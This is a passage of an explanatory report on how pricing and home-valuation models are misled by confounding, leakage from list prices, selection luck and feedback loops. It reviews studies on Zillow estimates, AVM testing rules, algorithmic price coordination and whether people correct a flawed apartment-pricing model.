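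Double ML's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the method estimates one response to discounts for all products together and so was likely to get nearly every case right or nearly every case wrong. Checking only the direction is also a lenient test, since a model that predicts a trivial fall passes. Wrong directions need not come from confounding. Discounts in weeks of strong demand, for instance, would make a model more likely to predict a fall, and so to pass. Some failures were predictions of exactly no change, which LightGBM made in 2.8% of the cereal cases. These counted as wrong.

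The second experiment used simulated sales, for which the true effect is known. The simulator covers 40 facial-tissue products in 731 stores over three years, with prices and promotions modelled on real store records. Each dataset has two versions. In the confounded version, shops offer deeper discounts when demand is unusually high for reasons missing from the records. In the other, discounts don't depend on that demand. Both versions use the same random draws, so a difference in a model's scores can be attributed to the confounding. Hong and colleagues tried 32 price changes, each to one product or brand, and averaged the counterfactual errors.

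They also varied the amount of data, from 100 store-weeks to 102,340 for the models that could handle that much. More data generally improved the forecasts, with or without confounding. Without confounding, it also generally improved the predicted effects of price, but with confounding, the counterfactual error of every model without instruments stayed flat or rose. More data only brings a model's estimate closer to the value given by the hotel formula, which depends on how the seller set prices, not on the number of records.

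On the full panel, LightGBM's counterfactual error was 0.092 with confounding and 0.066 without. TabPFN, on 6,400 store-weeks, scored 0.094 and 0.052. On the confounded data, a model that predicted no response to price would score 0.144, and one given the true demand would still score 0.042 because the recorded prices are rounded. With confounding, both models' errors were therefore about halfway between those two scores. Yet their forecasts were, if anything, slightly better with confounding, because the price then carried extra information about demand.

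Confounding didn't raise the error of three models, TabFM, CCPFN and Chronos-2. They worked from much less data per prediction, so they may have understated the response to price even without confounding. Confounding that exaggerates the response would partly offset this. CCPFN's specialised training gave it no clear advantage. Its developers generated the training examples on the assumption that the model receives every factor that affects both price and sales, but sales records rarely include them all.

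The simulations cover a single product category and one form of demand. Hong and colleagues used the foundation models without fine-tuning, so the results describe what a retailer gets by default. Fine-tuning on ordinary sales would still train the models on the same confounded prices, but a different training target might work better.

### Accuracy as a way to choose between models

Forecast accuracy has some value for choosing a demand model. *Testing World Models on Actions They Have Never Seen* (Iyer, 2026) simulated shops in which the effect of any price was known, and kept eight pricing plans out of the training data, such as 60% discounts and lasting changes to the regular price. It compared 25 versions of three kinds of model: LightGBM, a standard log-linear regression, and a "world model", a neural network that tracks each product's state and projects it forward under a given plan.

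Across all 25 versions, those that forecast better also tended to predict the withheld plans better, with rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.66. Much of that correlation came from differences between kinds of model. Among the 12 versions of the world model, the correlation was 0.64 and 0.43 in the two simulated settings when shops placed promotions at random. When shops placed promotions in weeks of strong demand, it was mostly negative and reached −0.69, so versions that forecast better were usually less reliable for new prices. According to Iyer, the versions that forecast best had learned the most from the shops' past plans, and had therefore learned the wrong effect. In one setting, however, the correlation was close to zero when the link between promotions and demand was strongest.

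More accurate versions of LightGBM lost more revenue when used to choose a regular price, even when promotions were random, so confounding can't be the whole explanation. The models didn't receive the regular price as a feature, so they treated a lasting price cut as a temporary offer. In one setting, the world model predicted 6.4 times the true gain in sales from a lasting 10% cut. Its choice of regular price lost 9.5% of revenue, compared with 4.2% for LightGBM, although their forecast errors were almost identical (0.362 for the world model and 0.355 for LightGBM). Tests on held-out weeks under the usual plan showed little of this problem.

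*Counterfactual Inference for Consumer Choice Across Many Product Categories* (2019) had already warned that a demand model's fit to held-out data doesn't reliably show whether it can predict sales when prices change. Iyer's results suggest that the danger is greatest when developers tune the settings of a model they have already chosen, which is also when they rely most on held-out fit.

### Picking the best of many scores

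Developers often try dozens of settings and keep the one that scores best, and part of a winning score is luck. Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, measured this with simulated traders in a market whose returns were pure noise. Every strategy was worthless, but any one of them had about a 5% chance of passing the test. The table shows how often the best strategy passed when tested on the same records used to choose it.

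| Strategies tried | Best one passes the test |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% |
| 10 | 40.2% |
| 50 | 92.3% |
| 100 | 99.9% |

Trying variants of one model reduces this effect because their results are similar, but does not remove it. Nikolopoulos tried 400 settings of a boosted-tree model, which by one measure amounted to about three independent strategies. The best setting still passed in 88% of the runs.

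Testing the winning strategy on a later period that played no part in the choice guards against luck. In a separate simulation, the best of 100 worthless strategies passed such a test only 5.5% of the time. But the test does not detect leakage. A strategy with access to the next day's return passed every time in both periods. A valuation model that receives the transfer tax would also pass if the tester's records include the tax.

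These figures probably exaggerate the role of luck in pricing. Stock returns are very hard to predict, whereas floor area and season have large, real relationships with prices and sales, so luck should make up less of a pricing model's score. Splitting records at random can cause leakage, but it doesn't always change the score much. When Nikolopoulos forecast the volatility of the American stock market, the explained variance was 21.2% in random tests and 21.1% in chronological ones.

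A later test period doesn't help with confounding, as long as the seller keeps setting prices in the same way.

### The sales that nobody sees

A bad price that passes every test can also go unnoticed in the accounts, because a seller sees sales only at the price it charged. Like the shop with the hoodies, it can compare those sales only with sales on other days, when demand may have been different.

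Suppose the hotel follows the advice to raise its price from $150 to $200, just as demand rises by 20%. At $150 it would have sold 120 rooms and made a profit of $6,000. At $200 it sells about 51 rooms and makes $5,063. The manager remembers making $5,000 before the change, so the new price looks like a small success, although it has cost the hotel $937 a night.

With normal demand, the hotel would sell a quarter fewer rooms than the model predicted, and a manager would notice. But hotels have quiet months, and one with 25% less demand would produce the same shortfall even if the model were right. Averaging over more nights evens out random variation between nights, but it doesn't remove the effect of a slow season or a new competitor that happens to arrive at the same time as the new price.

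Estimates of the lost profit therefore depend on assumptions about sales that never took place. Using historical loan-rate data, Bertsimas and Kallus estimated that a method allowing for confounding could recover 36–70% of the profit lost to purely predictive pricing. The method assumes that the recorded features account for the link between the rates offered and borrowers' demand, which the loan records alone can't confirm.

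### Rivals with the same error

Sales results are even less informative when competitors make the same mistake. Take two shops that sell similar products at no cost per unit. Each sells

q = 100 − 2p + r

where p is its own price and r is its rival's. If the two have always charged the same price, then r = p in the records, and a model that leaves out the rival's price learns q = 100 − p. It gets only half the true response to a shop's own price. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2020) describe this case in general: the model's estimate of the price effect is the shop's own effect minus the rival's.

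Each model recommends $50 and predicts 50 sales. If both shops follow the advice, each sells exactly 50 and makes $2,500. With correct models, they would have undercut each other until the price reached about $33, and each would have made only $2,222. The wrong models therefore predict sales perfectly, and the shops earn more because customers pay more. The error appears only if one shop changes its price while the other stays at $50. A cut to $37.50 would bring that shop 75 sales and $2,812, but its model predicts 62.5 sales and a drop in profit to $2,344, so the shop has no reason to try it.

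The shops' prices can become correlated even if they were set independently at first. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) analyses firms that first try random prices independently, then repeatedly fit a demand model to their own sales and charge the price it recommends. If the firms start with similar average prices, all above or all below the competitive level, their prices tend to move in the same direction. This correlation biases their models, and the bias keeps prices up. In some cases the final price is the one a monopolist would charge. Simulations based on the Boston rental market also produced prices above the competitive level for a broad range of starting points.

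This outcome depends on how the firms learn. Baek and colleagues cite two other studies in which firms kept making small, independent price experiments and ended up at the competitive price. *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (2026) shows that the bias also disappears if every seller's model includes every rival's price, but this is difficult in a market with many sellers.

Shared errors can also raise profits when firms set a price for each customer, because firms whose models make the same errors are less likely to undercut each other. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Creel and colleagues, 2025) models two firms that sell the same product. Each predicts whether a customer would pay the full price and offers a discount if not. Suppose a sale earns $3 at full price and $1 with the discount, and when only one firm offers the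 discount, 10% of customers who could afford the full price still buy from the other firm. Charging the full price to a customer who could afford it then earns a firm $1.50 on average if its rival does the same, but only $0.30 if the rival offers the discount.

Firms can benefit from sharing a pricing model even when it is considerably less accurate than separate ones. In one modeled case, where three quarters of customers were willing to pay full price, both firms did better with a shared model that was right 60% of the time than with independent models that were right 72% of the time. Customers were always worse off when the firms' errors were more alike.

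Jo and colleagues also tried this with California census data, using an income above $50,000 as a stand-in for willingness to pay full price. Each firm could use a random forest or a logistic regression. The logistic regression was simpler and less accurate, but its errors were more alike across the two firms. When the gap between the two prices was large enough and customers were sensitive to price, both firms earned more with the less accurate model.

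The study used simulated firms and customers, and it covers prediction errors of all kinds. Spurious features could plausibly cause shared errors, since firms that buy the same training data also get the same misleading correlations. How often this happens in real markets is unknown, and a firm could not tell from its own profits.

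## What happened when home valuation models relied on the list price?

A home's list price, the seller's asking price, is one of the best predictors of what it will sell for. Companies usually test valuation models on homes that have just sold, and most of those homes had a list price. But many of the homes that lenders need to value are not for sale, so they have no list price. So a model that relies heavily on list prices can do well in tests and much worse when a lender uses it on homes that aren't for sale.

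### Homes with and without a list price

The mortgage industry calls its valuation models automated valuation models, or AVMs. Lenders use them to approve home equity loans, check appraisals, value mortgage portfolios and manage existing loans, according to *AVMs Take Center Stage as New Rules Spotlight Performance* by Wierks, an executive at First American, which sells such models. *Governing the Ascendancy of Automated Valuation Models* (Brown and Engler, 2023) distinguishes lending-grade models from marketing-grade ones, which serve the public. The best-known public estimate is Zillow's Zestimate.

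Homeowners who take out home equity loans plan to keep their homes, so there is usually no current list price for the model to use.

Like the words of a listing, the list price is mainly a proxy for what the seller and the agent know about the home's condition. Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Interactions*, think it may be the strongest signal of value that Zillow can get for a home on the market. It is also partly a driver of the sale price, since buyers bargain from it and an owner who asks for too little will probably get too little. A model can reasonably use the list price to value a listed home, but testing the model on listed homes and then using it on unlisted ones is a case of leakage.

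Zillow and its competitor Redfin publish separate median errors for the two groups of homes. Half of a company's estimates differ from the sale price by less than its median error. The table combines Zillow's 2022 figures, as Fu and colleagues quote them, with later ones from Firks's *How Accurate Is a Zestimate?* and Real Estate Witch's *Redfin vs. Zillow Estimate*.

| Company and date | Median error, listed homes | Median error, unlisted homes |
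|---|---|---|
| Zillow, March 2022 | 1.9% | 6.9% |
| Zillow, June 2025 | 1.94% | 7.06% |
| Redfin, June 2025 | 1.93% | 7.38% |
| Zillow, August 2026 | 1.78% | 7.20% |

Zillow's latest error figures amount to about $7,100 on a $400,000 home if it is listed and $28,800 if it isn't. Four years of work on the model have not narrowed this gap.

The list price is probably only part of the reason Zillow's estimates are more accurate for listed homes. When a home is listed, the agent also updates its recorded facts and may report a renovation that the public records missed. The estimate is also made closer to the sale, so the market has less time to move. Homes that sell without being listed may also be unusual in ways that make them hard to value. To isolate the effect of the list price, Zillow would have to run the same model on the same homes with only that feature removed.

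Fu and colleagues came closer to an answer by tracking how Zillow's estimate changed when a home was listed. They recorded Zillow's pages for about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh roughly every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021, and analysed 39,407 listings. The estimate usually changed most right after the listing.

| City | Average list price | Average estimate before listing | Average estimate after listing |
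|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | $565,000 | $511,000 | $540,000 |
| Boston | $888,000 | $836,000 | $880,000 |
| Pittsburgh | $252,000 | $224,000 | $249,000 |

The averages after listing cover slightly fewer homes and may overstate the agreement, because Zillow withdrew some estimates, more often when they disagreed with the list price. But a regression on individual homes also found that the new estimate followed the list price far more than it followed the old estimate. A 1% higher list price went with a 0.72% higher new estimate, while a 1% higher old estimate went with a new estimate only 0.25% higher.

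Zillow and the seller could both have been reacting to the same news about the market. To check, Fu and colleagues compared homes they had recorded the day before listing with homes they had recorded the day after. The link between estimate and list price was only slightly stronger the day after, when a 1% higher list price went with a 0.60% higher estimate, against 0.57% the day before. The sudden jump in the estimates is better evidence that they relied on the list price.

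Before a home was listed, Zillow's estimates were mostly below its eventual sale price. In the three months or so after listing, the updated estimates were mostly above it, probably because sellers tend to ask for more than they get.

### Testing a model before the home is listed

Kennedy (2023), chief executive of the testing company AVMetrics, described the company's method at the time in a letter to federal regulators. Each quarter, AVMetrics sent vendors the addresses of 750,000 to 1.2 million recently sold homes but withheld the sale prices. The vendors had 48 hours to return their estimates, which AVMetrics then compared with the sale prices.

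Vendors can still get a home's list price when the sale price is withheld from them. In the three cities that Fu and colleagues studied, sales closed an average of 69 to 94 days after listing, depending on the city, so vendors had plenty of time to collect the list price. Wierks writes that vendors may even build in a "snap to" rule that moves the estimate to the list price. Such a rule makes it much easier to meet the industry's usual target, which is for 90% of estimates to fall within 10% of the sale price.

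Suppose one model copies the list price when there is one and is otherwise off by about 12%, while another ignores list prices and is always off by about 7%. If homes sell within 2% of their list price, the first model will be more accurate in any test on recent sales. But homes used for home equity loans usually aren't listed for sale, so a lender who chooses the first model because of that test will get errors almost twice as large as the second model's.

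The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, tested for this behavior directly in 2024. According to Wierks, it compared how five vendors' models had valued the same 10,000 randomly drawn homes in 34 counties from 2018 to 2023, and kept the vendors' names confidential. AEI graded the models on how many homes they covered, how well they predicted later sales, how well they tracked the housing market as a whole, and "bounciness", which is how often an estimate jumped by at least 10% and then moved back by at least 5%.

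The remaining criterion was "springiness", the tendency of an estimate to jump to the list price or sale price. Scores varied more on springiness than on any other criterion, and some vendors failed.

Wierks gives no individual scores, and First American advertises a model that recent listings don't influence, so the company benefits from the attention. Still, following one home over time is a good way to detect reliance on the list price. A home's value seldom changes on the day its owner lists it, so a jump in the estimate that day must come from the listing. The listing may also update facts about the home, such as the number of bathrooms, and a model should respond to those. Springiness therefore probably overstates reliance on the list price itself.

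Wierks also describes a new test that AVMetrics planned to introduce later that year. Vendors would value every home in the country each month, more than 100 million, instead of a list of sold homes. AVMetrics would store the estimates and compare them with prices that came later. Vendors couldn't use list prices that didn't exist yet or tell which homes would be in the test.

HouseCanary's *Why Prelist Benchmarks Matter More for AVM Accuracy* also recommends comparing the sale price with an estimate made before the home was listed. This test better shows how the model will do on unlisted homes, but it's somewhat harsh because if an owner renovates before selling, the old estimate will look too low even if it was right at the time. It also leaves out homes that never sell, which include many of those that home equity lenders value.

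Clear Capital's *A Lender's Guide to the Top 3 AVM Testing Methods* discusses another method, which compares a model's estimates with appraisals made for refinancing instead of with sale prices. A home being refinanced normally has no list price, so the test matches the lender's situation well. But an appraisal is one person's opinion of value, and a model could score well by reproducing appraisers' mistakes.

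### The case for using list prices

Vendors can point out that using list prices makes their estimates more accurate. RPR's *What are RVM® and AVM estimated values?* describes two estimates for estate agents. One uses only recorded sales. The other also uses listings, and RPR calls it its most accurate. An agent pricing a listed home would have little reason to ignore the listing.

Veros, another vendor, argued in 2025 that the right test depends on how the lender will use the model and what information the lender will have then. It compared tests based on purchases, refinancing appraisals and estimates made before listing. By this reasoning, hiding the list price makes for an unfair test of a model built for purchase loans, because the lender will have that price.

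It makes sense to test a valuation model separately for each use, but that doesn't settle what a purchase lender needs. Suppose a home is worth $400,000, the seller asks $440,000 and an eager buyer agrees. A model that copies the list price will return about $440,000, and the lender will see no problem. Because most homes sell close to their list price, the model will still have an excellent accuracy score. But the lender needs the estimate most in the few cases where the agreed price is wrong. In those cases, a model that ignores the list price may be more useful, even if it is less accurate overall.

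### What the US rule requires

In 2024, six US financial regulators finalised a rule on valuation models (Mintz, *Six Agencies Finalize Rule on Safeguards for AI Real Estate Valuation Models*, 2024). The rule took effect on October 1, 2025, and applies to companies that make mortgages or package them for investors, when they use a model to value a borrower's main home for certain loans.

These companies must have policies and controls designed to meet five standards:

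- ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates
- protect against manipulation of the data
- avoid conflicts of interest
- test and review random samples
- comply with laws against discrimination

None of the five standards mentions list prices. A lender could apparently meet the testing standard with a random sample of recent sales, even if the vendor had the list price of every home in the sample. The lender could likewise base a high level of confidence on results that don't carry over to unlisted homes.

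Kennedy objected to this looseness when the rule was a draft. He put it at the "completely flexible" end of the scale and predicted that many lenders would do as little as possible until regulators told them what was inadequate. He wrote that very few lenders have the data and staff to test a model properly. The agencies estimated that compliance would take a small institution 40 hours over three years and then 5 hours a year, while Kennedy thought rigorous testing for discrimination alone would need 100 to 400 hours a year. AVMetrics sells testing, so it would gain from a stricter rule. Cotality's *The 2024 federal AVM ruling* (2025) describes the final rule as substantially like the draft, so his objection still applies.

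The industry has dealt with one of the problems he raised, which was that lenders couldn't compare the confidence scores they got from different vendors. *MISMO Launches Confidence Score Standard for AVMs* (Dohnert, 2025) gives the example of three vendors that rate their estimates of the same home "92", "B" and "High". MISMO, the mortgage industry's standards body, released a common score a few weeks before the rule took effect. The common score makes models easier to compare, but if a vendor calculates it from errors on recently listed homes, it will overstate the model's accuracy on other homes.

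The rule also doesn't cover estimates that websites show to the public, although Brown and Engler had recommended regulating those too. Public estimates create a separate problem because sellers and buyers see them before agreeing on a price.

### When the estimate affects the sale price

A homeowner who checks Zillow's estimate before listing may base the list price partly on it. Zillow then updates the estimate to follow the list price, buyers see both numbers, and the eventual sale becomes training data. If the original estimate was too high, the sale price may be too high as well, which makes the estimate look more accurate than it was.

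Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, built a mathematical model of this loop. Let v be a home's true value, which they define as the average price it would fetch if nobody saw an estimate. The displayed estimate is v + e, where e is its error. Buyers and sellers give the estimate a weight α and their own judgment a weight 1 − α. On average the home then sells for

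(1 − α)v + α(v + e) = v + αe

Zillow never observes a home's true value, v, so it measures its error against the sale price. On average, the estimate moves the sale price away from v by a fraction α of the true error, e, so the measured error is (1 − α)e. For example, if a home is worth $400,000, the estimate is $440,000 and α is 15%, the home sells for $406,000 on average. The estimate is $40,000 too high but appears to be only $34,000 too high.

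The loop becomes stronger if people give more weight to estimates that look accurate. Malik and Manzoor assume that they set the weight at

α = σ²/(σ² + R²)

where σ is the typical error in people's own valuations and R is the error that Zillow reports. Let R₀ be the error that Zillow would have measured before showing its estimates to anyone. Ignoring some very small terms, R = (1 − α)R₀. Putting this into the formula for α leaves two kinds of stable outcome:

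α = 1, or α(1 − α) = σ²/R₀²

The left side of the second equation can't exceed 1/4, so that equation has a solution only if R₀ is at least twice σ. If the estimate starts out accurate enough that R₀ is less than twice σ, people end up relying on it completely.

Malik and Manzoor give an example in which people misjudge a home's value by $10,000. The table shows this example for two starting levels of accuracy. In each round, people adjust how much they rely on the model based on the last reported error.

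| Round | Weight, if R₀ is $20,000 | Reported error | Weight, if R₀ is $14,142 | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 0 | $20,000 | 0 | $14,142 |
| 1 | 0.20 | $16,000 | 0.33 | $9,428 |
| 2 | 0.28 | $14,382 | 0.53 | $6,655 |
| 3 | 0.33 | $13,482 | 0.69 | $4,341 |
| Eventually | 0.50 | $10,000 | 1 | $0 |

In the more accurate case, every home eventually sells for exactly what the algorithm estimates, so the reported error is zero even though sale prices still differ from the homes' true values. By the paper's formulas, the typical gap between a home's sale price and its true value would rise from about $4,100 without the estimates to about $13,500 with them. Without the estimates, people make different errors and bargaining removes most of them, but bargaining doesn't remove an error that the buyer and seller both got from Zillow.

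A better algorithm can therefore do more harm than a worse one, but only under strong assumptions. Everyone must see the estimate and believe the reported error, and Zillow must not correct for its own influence. If people knew the true error, the loop would stop reinforcing itself. The paper also states that the algorithm's true error grows with reliance, but that effect is tiny when many homes sell, and the main term in the derivation implies that the error shrinks as reliance grows. The harm in the model comes almost entirely from people relying too much on the algorithm, rather than from the algorithm getting worse.

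The model doesn't predict a housing bubble either. It assumes that errors differ from home to home, so some owners get too much and others too little. Owners who dislike risk may be worse off, while those who don't mind it can benefit from agreeing on a price more quickly.

Malik and Manzoor offer one sign of overconfidence at Zillow, though they don't treat it as confirmation. The company revised its algorithm in June 2021, and in the following three months its average error fell from 4.36% to 3.41% of the sale price. Yet the range it displayed around each estimate widened from 22.69% to 24.66%. The earlier ranges may have been too narrow, but Zillow could also have changed how it calculated them.

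### How much people rely on the estimate

To measure reliance, Malik and Manzoor used the fact that Zillow recalculates past estimates when it revises its algorithm. Zillow's site showed a value of $122,000 for one Boston home on January 1, 2020. After an update a month later, it showed $148,000 for that same date. If the revised figure is closer to the truth, anyone who looked in January saw an estimate that was much too low.

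Researchers compared homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh whose displayed estimates had been at least 1% too high with similar homes whose estimates had been at least 1% too low. The average error was 7.1% in each direction, a difference of 14.2 percentage points. The homes with high estimates sold for 2.2% more than those with low estimates. Dividing 2.2 by 14.2 gives a reliance of about 15%, so an estimate $10,000 higher raises the sale price by about $1,500. Reliance ranged from about 10% for expensive homes to 50% for the cheapest, which averaged around $50,000.

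Fu and colleagues found a much larger effect on list prices. A 1% rise in the estimate before listing raised the list price by 0.66%. The increase was 0.88% in Austin, where sellers don't have to disclose sale prices, and 0.55% in Pittsburgh, where they do. After listing, a 1% higher estimate raised the sale price by 0.26%, even when the list price stayed the same, and sellers found a buyer faster.

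The two papers' results differ only partly because a seller can ask for more without getting it. Malik and Manzoor also looked at list prices, which were only 1.4% higher for homes with estimates that were too high. That is about 0.1% for each extra 1% in the estimate, less than a sixth of the other paper's figure, although both papers use Zillow data from the same cities and overlapping years.

Both results could be too high for the same reason that bathrooms got a weight in the worked example on home size. Fu and colleagues used an instrument, the average estimate of similar homes in other neighborhoods that Zillow had rarely shown on the seller's page. Sellers probably never looked at those homes. But Zillow chose them for their similarity, so their average estimate may reflect qualities of the seller's home that the study's other features don't capture. A seller who knew about those qualities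 would ask for more even without visiting Zillow.

Malik and Manzoor compare old and revised estimates of the same home's value. Unless the revised estimate contains everything useful in the old one, the old one will help predict the sale price even if nobody saw it, making reliance look too high. Leakage could bias the result the other way. If Zillow had used the sale itself when it recalculated the estimate, the old estimate would add little to the prediction, and reliance would look too low.

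People surely rely on the estimates to some extent. Fu and colleagues also compared homes whose updated estimate was just above the list price with homes whose estimate was just below it. The homes with the higher estimates found a buyer in about 17% less time but didn't sell for noticeably more. Laboratory experiments on anchoring, the tendency of people's judgments to shift toward a number they have just seen, also suggest that the estimates influence people.

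If the true reliance is 15%, the distortion in reported accuracy is modest. A reported error of 6.9% would mean a true error of about 8.1%. Mistakes would also fade quickly as they passed from home to home. Malik and Manzoor estimate that a sale price $10,000 higher raises Zillow's estimates for about 25 similar homes by $2,000 or more each. A $2,000 increase in a home's estimate would add only $300 to its price if it then sold.

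The more extreme predictions also hold only if people rely more on estimates that appear more accurate. Fu and colleagues found that sellers relied slightly more on estimates with wide ranges, which Zillow regarded as less certain. This could still fit Malik and Manzoor's formula if those homes are also harder for their owners to value. But it means a narrower range alone may not increase reliance as much as the model assumes.

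### Looking for lasting errors after the 2020 shock

Fu and colleagues used the start of the COVID-19 pandemic to test whether Zillow's estimates prolong market disturbances. They looked at homes that were already listed when the US government declared a national emergency on March 13, 2020, and found buyers by the end of April. The sellers had set their prices without knowing the shock was coming, so the ratio of sale price to list price showed how it had affected each neighborhood.

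Relative to 2019, the ratio rose by an average of 5.5 percentage points in the best-performing third of neighborhoods and fell by 11.2 points in the worst-performing third. If the estimates had made these changes persist, prices should have stayed higher in the first group and lower in the second. After April, however, neither group's estimates, list prices or sale prices differed significantly from those in neighborhoods that had seen little change. Homes in the worst-performing neighborhoods did take longer to sell.

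The test rules out the largest feared effects but not smaller ones. In the worst-hit neighborhoods, later sale prices were 1.3% lower than expected, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. If half of the original fall had persisted, the study could easily have missed it. Fu and colleagues add that a later shock in the opposite direction might have hidden the effect, and that small or gradual disturbances might spread more easily than a well-known one.

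The result also doesn't contradict Malik and Manzoor, whose model produces random errors in the estimates for individual homes and no drift across a neighborhood. A direct test of their theory would compare Zillow's reported error with its error on homes whose estimates nobody saw. Zillow could run this test by hiding a random sample of estimates or by adding small random errors to them, as Malik and Manzoor suggest. They doubt Zillow has much incentive to do so, because estimates that look accurate attract visitors and advertising.

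Fu and colleagues propose two reasons why disturbances might not spread. Zillow hides estimates that are too uncertain, and people pay less attention to estimates when Zillow has been wrong about nearby homes. The evidence for the second reason is weak. The estimates' effect on list prices was roughly 0.67, and it was only about 0.02 smaller where Zillow's recent estimates had been least accurate than where they had been most accurate. Sellers also discounted estimates that seemed too low more than those that seemed too high, so upward errors may last longer.

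### Zillow's home-buying business

People sometimes cite the failure of Zillow Offers as an example of a pricing model misled by its data. The business bought homes directly from their owners, repaired them and resold them. In November 2021 Zillow announced it would close the business, and its chief executive, Rich Barton, said home prices had proved far less predictable than the company had expected.

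That describes a failure to forecast the market, which is different from relying on a spurious feature. Zillow had to predict what a home would sell for months after buying it, while the pandemic was moving prices sharply. A model that used only genuine drivers of price could have made the same mistake.

Buying directly from owners also creates a problem that doesn't depend on spurious features. Suppose a company's offers are right on average, but too high for half of homes and too low for the other half, and owners have some idea of what their homes are worth. Owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high, so the company overpays on average for the homes it buys. Many of the homes bought directly from owners had no current list price, so the larger error for unlisted homes is probably the better guide to how far off the offers could be.

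Malik and Manzoor argue that companies like Zillow are well placed to profit from the feedback loop, because they can spread random errors over many homes and have better data than ordinary sellers. If Zillow had that advantage, it wasn't enough to save its home-buying business. To show that a spurious feature contributed to the failure, someone would need to find a feature that raised Zillow's offers without raising resale prices. Zillow didn't identify one in its explanation.

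## Why do people who see the recommendation accept it?

Many sellers have a person check the recommended price before charging it. That person may know things that aren't in the sales records, such as a trade fair in town or an awkward floor plan, and could therefore catch errors that don't show up in accuracy tests or sales results. The most direct evidence on whether people catch such errors comes from four online experiments in which people priced New York apartments with help from a model that overvalued bathrooms.

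### Pricing apartments with a flawed model

For *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues recruited 3,800 participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and registered their hypotheses before each experiment. Participants saw eight facts about an apartment, including its floor area, its number of bedrooms and bathrooms, and its distance from the subway, and estimated its sale price. Most also saw a model's prediction.

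The model was a least-squares regression trained on sales on Manhattan's Upper West Side from 2013 to 2015, and it explained 82% of the variance in price. Some participants saw the weight on each feature, while others saw only the model's prediction. One version of the model used two features, bathrooms and floor area, and the other used all eight. Both versions had the same weights on bathrooms and floor area, and the researchers chose ordinary apartments for which the two rounded predictions were identical. Any difference between the groups' answers therefore had to come from how the model was presented.

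Both versions added $350,000 to the price for every bathroom, and the researchers used two test apartments to exploit this. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which both versions overpriced. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model's price for it was $700,000 higher than for an otherwise identical apartment with one bathroom. The invented apartment had no sale price, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues were confident that the model overpriced it, since nobody would pay that much for two extra bathrooms in so small a space.

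The researchers call the model's value for an extra bathroom unreasonably high when nothing else changes, but they don't explain where it came from. Bathrooms may be acting as a proxy, as in the worked example on home size, but the experiments didn't test this interpretation. Whatever the cause, the participants' model did well on ordinary apartments and badly on those with more bathrooms than is usual for their bedrooms and floor area.

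The first experiment had 1,250 participants. They practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each, then priced another ten ordinary apartments and the two odd ones. For each test apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction and gave their own estimate. A comparison group priced the apartments without a model.

The model helped people estimate the prices of the ordinary apartments. Their average error was $331,000 without it and $232,000 to $248,000 with it, though people who had the model would have done better by copying its predictions. On the real two-bathroom apartment, people who had the model made larger errors than people who didn't, even though they corrected part of its mistake. Those who saw its workings made larger errors than those who saw only its prediction.

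The invented apartment produced a similar pattern. The table gives the average estimates. Lower estimates are better because the model's price was too high. The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, in case New York prices had confused people.

| What participants saw | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, with workings | $1.48 million | $146,000 |
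| Eight features, with workings | $1.38 million | $136,000 |
| Two features, prediction only | $1.36 million | $132,000 |
| Eight features, prediction only | $1.25 million | $122,000 |

The researchers had expected the opposite. People who saw the model's workings could see the $350,000 weight while looking at an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the two-feature version, they could also roughly guess the model's prediction, with an average error of $132,000, compared with $206,000 or more in the other groups. They still corrected the model's price less.

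On ordinary apartments, all four groups departed from the model's predictions by similar amounts, between $144,000 and $164,000 on average. The people who saw only the prediction moved further from it than the others did on the apartment where the model was most wrong, so a general difference in how closely people followed the model doesn't explain the result.

### Guessing first and flagging the odd apartments

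In the third experiment, 1,000 participants instead priced all twelve test apartments before they knew there was a model. They then saw its prediction for each apartment and could revise their estimates. This time, those who saw the model's workings corrected the prices of the odd apartments about as well as those who didn't.

There are two plausible reasons. Pricing an apartment unaided makes people look at it, so they are more likely to notice that it has three bathrooms. The new order also changed which number was on the screen when people gave their final answer. In the first two experiments, it was their guess of the model's prediction, which would have been too high for the odd apartments, especially among people who could guess the prediction well. In the third, it was their own earlier estimate.

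The fourth experiment dropped the guessing step. All 800 participants used the two-feature model, and half of them saw a message that flagged the two odd apartments as possible outliers. One was the invented apartment from before, and the other had the same rooms in only 350 square feet.

| What participants saw | Average estimate, 726 square feet | Average estimate, 350 square feet |
|---|---|---|
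| Workings, no flag | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Prediction only, no flag | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Workings and flag | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Prediction only and flag | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without the flag, people who saw the model's workings corrected it less, as before. Nobody had guessed the model's predictions this time, so guessing them can't be the whole cause. With the flag, estimates fell in both groups, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the workings gave people too much to look at and drew their attention away from the apartment. The results fit that explanation, but the experiments recorded only people's answers, so they don't show what anyone looked at or whether anyone understood why the model was wrong.

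A seller could use both remedies by asking staff for their own price before they see the recommendation and by using software to flag unusual items. Flags would help with apartments like these, which have a rare combination of features, but would do little for the hotel in the earlier example, because neither its busy nights nor its recommended price was unusual.

The participants were also members of the public doing a short task for a dollar or two. An estate agent would probably be quicker to question a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. But professionals have other reasons to accept a bad price, such as lack of time.

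### Hotel managers with a one-click option

In *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023) studied how managers at the nine hotels from their earlier demand study used the recommended prices. The outside company changed its recommendation for a given room and date about once a week, while managers changed the price about once every 35 days.

When users changed a price, they usually set it to the company's recommendation. Among rooms whose price had previously matched the recommendation, 84% of price changes matched the new recommendation exactly. Across all the records, about two thirds did.

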